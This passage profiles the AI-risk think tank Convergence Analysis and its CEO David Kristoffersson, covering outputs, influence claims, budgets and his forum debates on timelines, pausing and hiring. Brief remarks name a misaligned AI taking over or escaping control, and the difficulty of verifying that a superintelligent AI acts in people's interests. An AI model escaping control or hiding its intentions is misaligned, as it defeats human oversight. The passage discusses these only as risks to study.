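The launch announcement listed what readers could expect within three months. In March 2025, Convergence reported on its first year in the *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*. By its own count, it had published 20 articles, with over 170 pages on scenarios and over 300 on governance.

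Convergence kept several promises on time. It published a paper on registering AI chips in April 2024 and an overview of AI regulation in the United States, China and the European Union in May. It also published the scenario agenda and a series of scenario articles, and Christopher DiCarlo, a senior researcher, recorded 23 episodes of the promised podcast. The outputs in the review don't include a research agenda for the governance programme, a separate report on the theory of change (though the scenario agenda summarises it), or the two major technical reports on scenarios that Kristoffersson and Cheng had planned for 2024. Two long reports from February 2025 may have replaced these two. One describes seven paths to TAI by 2035, through more computing power or through AI that improves AI, and the other records a conference.

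That conference, Threshold 2030, was the largest project of the year. In October 2024, Convergence worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, to bring 25 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston. The participants considered three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, imagined the economy in each, drew causal diagrams, and made forecasts. The conference applied scenario planning to a narrower subject and led to much of what Convergence planned for 2025.

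Convergence also set up the AI Scenarios Network in July 2024, with more than 30 researchers, and called it the first cross-organisation coalition of its kind. The Centre for Future Generations confirms that the network met regularly to share and criticise work, but calls it an informal study group, which seems the better description.

The two books are imperfect evidence of what the institute achieved. Justin Bullock, a senior researcher at Convergence, edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, which has 49 chapters by 75 contributors, but work on it began in 2020, well before the relaunch. DiCarlo's *Building a God*, a 352-page introduction to AI for general readers, came out in January 2025, too late for the review to show whether it had changed anyone's mind.

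### How much influence did it have?

Convergence Analysis's strongest claims of influence were about regulation. It wrote that its advice to the US Bureau of Industry and Security had "directly informed" a proposed reporting rule for AI developers, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI included specific language from its recommendations. As far as the public record shows, both claims rest on Convergence's own account.

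The dates make the American claim hard to assess. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published the proposal on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. Convergence linked its influence to its report on model registries, which are official lists where developers must register their AI models. That report came out in October, too late to shape the proposal. Convergence may have advised the Bureau earlier, or it may have commented only after the proposal was published, in which case its advice could have affected only the final rule.

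The proposal would have made companies report every quarter on their most advanced models and largest computing clusters. According to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, by the law firm Steptoe, it rested mainly on the Defense Production Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Government Technology reported that President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which was two months before Convergence listed the proposal among the year's achievements. The review doesn't mention the revocation. The claim about Europe is also provisional, because the EU didn't publish the final code until July 2025 and the review can only have referred to a draft.

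Some of Convergence's smaller claims are more specific. It reported working with researchers from the think tanks RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on a proposal for a chip registry, which reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee through Representative Michael McCaul but was then shelved. It also said that its overview of AI regulation was its most-read publication of 2024, and that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, added the overview to its governance curriculum. The consultation report for the Paris AI summit cited Convergence's work on registries several times, according to Convergence.

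Nearly all of this influence came from the governance programme. Its most-read publication was a survey of existing laws, which is much closer to Max's "easy wins" than to the foundational research that Kristoffersson had defended in 2019. Other researchers praised the scenario work, and it led to a conference, but Convergence named no decision that a government or company had changed because of it. A year is a short time in which to influence such decisions, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against the scenario programme.

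### Budgets and growth plans

The 2024 budget was $950,000. Staff cost $768,000, the conference $77,000, travel $25,000 and everything else $80,000. Convergence Analysis reported raising about $800,000 that year, including $300,000 that earlier donors had already promised. The Future of Life Institute provided almost half the total, giving $280,000 for work on the concentration of power and also paying for the conference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on existential risk, gave $87,000, and new individual donors gave $50,000.

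The tax return shows a higher income, $964,890. It also covers hosted projects and may count some gifts in a different year. Cause IQ, a directory of American charities, lists a $250,000 grant from DAFgiving360 in the year to June 2024. DAFgiving360 passes on money for donors who keep accounts with it, so we can't tell from the grant who the donor was.

Convergence budgeted $875,000 for 2025, including $825,000 for staff, and expected to run out of money in June. It needed $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve. According to its tax return, it had $422,437 in cash at the end of 2024. That would have lasted just under six months at the planned rate of spending, which fits the June date. But Convergence also raised $200,000 in January and February, enough for nearly three more months, so it may have been holding part of the cash for its hosted projects.

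It offered donors three plans:

| Plan | Amount sought | New staff | Money lasts until | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $880,000 | 0 | July 2026 | $8,100 |
| Moderate growth | $1,850,000 | 5 | January 2027 | $7,300 |
| Strategic growth | $4,150,000 | 11 | January 2028 | $6,900 |

The last column assumes that the nine existing staff stay, that all the new staff start at once, and that the plans run for 12, 18 and 30 months. The cost per person falls as the institute grows, although the new staff include a communications director, a fundraiser and senior researchers. The larger plans look underfunded if Convergence meant to hire everyone at the start, but it may have meant to hire gradually.

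### A change of direction in 2025

Convergence called its largest new project the AGI Social Contract. The project is about how people would earn a living, and who would share in the wealth, if AI could do most jobs. These questions had come up at the Threshold 2030 conference, and Convergence argued that the subject was almost untouched, with no concrete policy proposals and no organisations working on it. The subject may well have been neglected, but this was an overstatement. Modeling Cooperation, one of the projects Convergence hosted, had already drafted a paper on a concrete proposal, windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise in advance to share extreme profits.

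A second line of work followed *The Manhattan Trap*, a January 2025 paper about a possible American race to build superintelligence. A government would race because it believed superintelligence would give overwhelming power to whoever had it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if that is true, the race itself is extremely dangerous and international cooperation is the better strategy. Convergence then supervised junior researchers on related projects.

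Convergence's most radical idea was an exploratory project called "AGI is Near". Convergence thought that AGI or TAI might well arrive within five years. In that case, it wrote, standard approaches such as "normal academic research, advocacy and think tank operations" might no longer be effective. This doubt extended to Convergence's own work as a think tank. It is a reasonable doubt, because a report can take a year to write and another to reach officials, and its recommendations can take several more to become law.

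However, this argument for urgency fits poorly with the growth plans for which the same document seeks more money. The largest plan would have paid for 30 months of work, half of the five years, and most of the new posts were for researchers, communications and fundraising, the ordinary staff of a think tank. The two can be reconciled if extra staff would help Convergence find faster ways to work, but the review doesn't say what those would be.

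Faster work might mean responding to governments while they are still deciding. The Trump administration, for example, asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan by 15 March 2025. Kristoffersson and Gwyn Glasser, a researcher who had joined in 2024, reportedly wrote recommendations for the plan, though the Impact Review from March 2025 doesn't list these recommendations. In a November 2024 report that shows its general approach to the new government, the institute looked for AI safety projects that would also serve national security and so appeal to a Republican administration.

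### The institute since mid-2025

Convergence still existed after the month in which it had expected to run out of money. Cause IQ lists its California charity registration as current on 16 July 2025, but that proves only that the legal entity survived. The latest return on Siviq covers 2024, which is too early to show whether donors filled the funding gap or whether all nine staff stayed. Shovelain posted three essays on LessWrong between March and May 2025, on limited forms of AI, on how measures fail when people optimise for them, and on arms races. As far as the public record shows, Kristoffersson is still CEO.

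Convergence has also advertised its hosting service to other groups in an undated post, *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives grants for a project, pays its team and files its tax paperwork, so that the project needn't set up its own charity. Convergence charges about 7% of what a project spends and asks that it spend at least $100,000 a year. It promises an answer within two weeks of a first call. The service is older than the post, since Convergence was already hosting Modeling Cooperation and the pandemic project in 2022.

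Sponsorship helps small teams start quickly, which suits an institute that expects to have little time, but it can't add much to the institute's own finances. At a 7% fee, the two hosted projects would have brought in less than $4,000 in 2024. Convergence would have to host projects spending almost $12 million a year in total to cover the staff budget it set for 2025.

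## Kristoffersson's views on AI priorities, hiring and funding

Kristoffersson has given his own views mostly in comments on the EA Forum and LessWrong, usually in replies of a few paragraphs. The comments contain less argument than the essays, but he wrote them alone.

### What is still worth knowing about timelines

The fullest of these comments replies to Holly Elmore, who leads the protest and lobbying group PauseAI US and campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, published on 9 April, Elmore (2025) argued that the risk of an AI catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that people already knew enough to act. Elmore wrote that a good plan should work whether AGI comes early or late, so anyone who changes plans with every new forecast has probably chosen a fragile one. Elmore had seen people drop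 promising projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which usually turned out worse. In Elmore's view, they forgot that a project does some good before its peak, and that AGI may come later than the median forecast.

Kristoffersson replied the same day. He agreed that fixating on the date of AGI won't be productive for most people, and he liked the call for plans that are robust to timelines, though he wasn't sure it implied Elmore's advice to call one's representatives. But he disagreed that "we know what we need to know". He thought the useful question was "at what times will a number of things happen", including the stages of technology after AGI, AI's interaction with the wider world, and the kinds of AI that will exist, because the right safety and governance measures depend on the answers. He didn't want everyone to work on this, but thought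 it deserved "very strong efforts", because the most important thing is to identify the right problem to solve. The same reasoning underlies Convergence's scenario programme, so he was also defending his institute's work.

Elmore answered that our knowledge is too coarse for anyone to plan important moves around the kinds of AI that might exist. Elmore thinks the only real chance of influence is to slow development and create democratic oversight, and that steering the technology might become possible once a pause has provided the time.

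The dispute is partly about how accurate a forecast must be before it is useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of AI are equally likely. One safety measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points if the first kind arrives and by nothing if the second does. Another measure does the reverse. Campaigning for a pause lowers the risk by 4 points either way. Picking a measure at random lowers it by 3 points on average. Picking one using a forecast that is right with probability *p* lowers it by 6*p* points on average, which is more than 4 only if *p* is above 2/3. A forecast that is right 60% of the time is better than chance, but using it lowers the risk by only 3.6 points, so campaigning is still the better choice.

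Other commenters doubted that timing matters so little to a pause campaign. calebp pointed out that campaigners need to know how fast to spend their money and whether "warning shots", alarming but survivable accidents, will come before society loses control. tlevin asked whether the most transformative models will resemble today's, since the value of current technical safety research depends on it. That question is very close to Kristoffersson's about kinds of AI. David Manheim, on the other side, thought that if society faces 90% unemployment or an existential risk, it needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven. This is a good argument against fussing over dates, but it doesn't address which danger is coming, and that matters because mass unemployment needs different laws from an AI that escapes control.

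Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a later essay on forecasting, sets a single threshold for planning, the point at which AI changes civilisation dramatically. Its examples are a misaligned AI being able to take over, half of all people having become permanently unemployable, or the pace of technological progress having doubled. These three events could come years apart, and a government would prepare differently for each, which supports Kristoffersson's view. One threshold may still be enough for someone deciding when their career should produce results.

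In 2025, Kristoffersson's own estimate for AGI was about ten years. In undated comments on LessWrong, he expected slower progress than the people he was answering. He agreed with one that two well-known estimates of the human brain's computing power were probably too high and that current algorithms were inefficient, both of which would bring AGI closer, but he didn't expect it so quickly. He accepted another's technological argument but would have multiplied its figures of 6 months and 2.5 years by two to four, giving one to two years and five to ten years. He thought he might be including more practical considerations.

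### Learning values and verifying behaviour

In the reply to Elmore, Kristoffersson also wrote that some classic AI safety problems had become less relevant. His example was "value learning", getting an AI to learn what people value, which seemed to him much easier than early safety advocates had thought. He wrote that verification was still unsolved, and that if people can't check that something vastly more intelligent than them is acting in their interests, "then we are in peril".

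He didn't explain the first claim, but language models are probably the reason. A standard worry was that an AI would pursue an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, with superhuman skill. This worry rests on the orthogonality thesis, the idea that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. But language models learn a lot from ordinary text about what people care about.

Some defenders of the older view reply that they always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care. If they are right, language models represent progress on a problem these defenders never thought was the main one. Their reply weakens Kristoffersson's first claim but strengthens the second, since it can be hard to tell an AI that cares about people from one that merely knows how such an AI would behave.

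Kristoffersson still accepts the orthogonality thesis. In an earlier LessWrong comment, he compared it with the general argument for caution about technology and tried to combine the two into one claim, that more capability isn't necessarily good, whether it goes to an AI, a person or a social system. In another comment, he wrote that no single AI safety method will be enough by itself.

### Strategy, consciousness and alignment work

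In 2024, some time after Convergence's scenario agenda, Kristoffersson ranked the kinds of work in a posted answer to an undergraduate's question about consciousness. The student had been reading the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who argues that without a scientific theory of consciousness, nobody can tell a conscious AI from a fake. The student wondered whether this slow and uncertain research was worth doing if AGI might be near.

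Kristoffersson called consciousness "a bit of a trap subject", because the word covers several complex questions and people use it differently. He suggested splitting it into narrower topics, such as higher-order thought (roughly, thinking about one's own mental states), subjective experience, the integration of the senses, self-awareness, and moral patienthood (whether a being's interests matter morally). He advised researchers to choose one of these and have a specific purpose for studying it. He considered AI strategy and AI governance the most valuable direct work on AI risk, so he thought research on consciousness could be useful where it clearly bears on them.

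This is good advice for choosing a project. A government deciding whether to protect AI systems from mistreatment needs to know about moral patienthood, and may not need a theory of how the senses combine. But the split doesn't answer Hoel, because the list includes subjective experience, which is the part he wants a theory of and which moral patienthood depends on in many views. Kristoffersson gave no argument for ranking strategy and governance first, though the ranking is what one would expect from the head of an institute devoted to both. In another comment from about the same time, he described himself as "kind of all-in on one cause", though he welcomed the Centre for Effective Altruism's plan to build its community around principles rather than particular causes.

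Despite his ranking, he doesn't dismiss technical work. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed that researchers practise on "narrowly superhuman" models, which already have the potential to outdo some people at a particular task. GPT-3, for example, contained a lot of medical information but tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. In one version of the idea, people who can't code would try to train a coding model as well as expert programmers could, as practice for supervising AI with more knowledge than any person.

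Cotra considered the objection that impressive results might attract more investment and speed up AI. The world was already spending about a hundred times as much on AI as on this sort of alignment work, so each extra dollar for alignment would have to attract about $100 of AI investment to speed up both in the same proportion. Kristoffersson replied that this is the wrong comparison if, as Shovelain argued, alignment work is closer to AGI than most AI research. If only a hundredth of general AI spending is that close, it equals the spending on alignment work, and Cotra's hundredfold margin disappears. Cotra doubted that alignment researchers would advance capabilities more effectively than an industry that was trying to. Kristoffersson still favoured the proposal but didn't say what decided it for him.

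### A question about pausing too early

On 4 May 2025, Kristoffersson returned to Elmore's thread to ask for Elmore's response to an argument the researcher Carl Shulman had made on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Shulman had argued that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of agreeing on one when it matters most, while AI is improving tremendously quickly. Kristoffersson didn't say that he agreed with Shulman, and he mentioned that a page on PauseAI's website that might have contained a response wouldn't load.

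Elmore thought trying to time a campaign like this was overcomplicated. People need to hear about a pause early and have time to think about it, because a warning shot will help the cause mainly if they already believe a pause could prevent such accidents. On this view, campaigning builds political capital instead of using it up. Will Aldred made a similar point by quoting the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who cites research finding that American presidents who get their plans through Congress gain influence for the next attempt.

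That evidence only partly fits the case. It shows that winning builds influence, but Shulman's worry, as Kristoffersson put it, also covers a campaign that pushes early and loses. Another commenter, GideonF, gave a better answer, arguing that a pause in the near future is very unlikely without a large rise in public concern, so campaigners are now mostly preparing for a time when concern does rise. People might still tire of the message before then. Kristoffersson didn't reply to any of these comments, so the thread doesn't show whether they changed his mind.

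### Hiring people from outside

The day after first answering Elmore, Kristoffersson joined a discussion about jobs. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025), gergo argued that skilled people who move into AI safety often fail early in the hiring process because they lack "context", meaning familiarity with the field's organisations, concepts, books, leading figures and history. The post has a long list of terms and names to learn, and advises newcomers to go to conferences and meet people. gergo considered the system far from ideal, and wrote the post as a guide to getting through it.

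Kristoffersson answered as a hiring manager who had tried not to hire only insiders, and warned that he might be in a minority. He needed candidates to care about impact, to take AI risk and "short-ish" timelines seriously, and to have thought seriously about both, but not to know the field's language, people or events. When gergo asked whether they would need at least some of the terms, Kristoffersson said a candidate should know what existential risk is and understand the idea of fast AI development, but needn't know the phrase "takeoff speed". He thought someone interested in a job at Convergence would probably grasp the idea of moral patienthood without having met the term. He added that people enjoy in-group language because it signals belonging, but that it can also shut others out. In his view, EA and AI safety groups had done "a bit too much in-group hiring".

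Kristoffersson and gergo disagree less than they seem to, since gergo also expects hiring managers to ask whether a candidate has thought deeply about timelines. Kristoffersson drops the vocabulary test but keeps a test of belief, which can also exclude outsiders. An experienced civil servant who thinks AGI is 40 years away might fail it, though an institute that studies scenarios could use someone who doubts the ones in which AGI arrives early. But a small team that thinks little time is left can't debate urgency again with every new colleague.

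Changing the test also helps only people who get to take it. Gergo guessed that 30% to 50% of paid jobs in the field are filled without an open hiring round, often through referrals. Conor Barnes put the share at over 80% for senior posts and about 20% for junior ones. If so, the experienced outsiders Kristoffersson hoped to reach are the least likely to hear of a vacancy. Another commenter, LeahC, suggested getting around this by hiring experienced professionals, such as lobbyists, for single projects and keeping those who fit.

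### Feedback from grantmakers

Kristoffersson has similarly complained that funders seldom tell applicants why they failed. In an undated post in *David Kristoffersson's quick takes*, probably from 2025 or later, he accepted that funders can't write individual feedback for everyone and proposed that they publish statistics instead. He was also sending the proposal directly to an unnamed funder.

A funder would score every application on the reasons it did well or badly, using either numbers or yes or no, and publish some of the totals. It might report, in Kristoffersson's hypothetical figures, that it had filtered out 30% of applications for not pursuing its AI safety objectives, and that with more money it would fund another 20% and look more closely at 40%. Other categories could cover applications that were too hard to understand or had a flaw in their theory of change. A funder could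 start with whatever it already tracks, and a more ambitious one could let applicants request some of their own scores by automated email.

Kristoffersson noted that donors would benefit too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, received about 911 applications in 2023 and funded 196. If it would have funded another 20% of applications with more money, donors would know that their money could support about 180 more projects, nearly doubling the number of grants. *Uncommon career advice*, a discussion on the EA Forum, suggests that applicants who learn they were rejected only for lack of money may become donors or fundraisers themselves.

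The totals are less useful to applicants. Someone who reads that a fifth of applications failed only for lack of money still doesn't know whether to try again. They could learn that from their individual scores, but the scores also make it easier to game the system. Kristoffersson admitted that people might do so, but said that if the criteria are good proxies for value, this will lead to clearer applications and better projects.

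This works for some of his categories. If a funder finds an application hard to understand, the obvious way to raise the score is to write more clearly, which helps everyone. But if the funder finds a flaw in the theory of change, the applicant can either fix the project or just rewrite the paragraph that describes it, and rewriting is much easier. The funder could reduce this problem by publishing totals for every category and giving individual scores only where the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the work.
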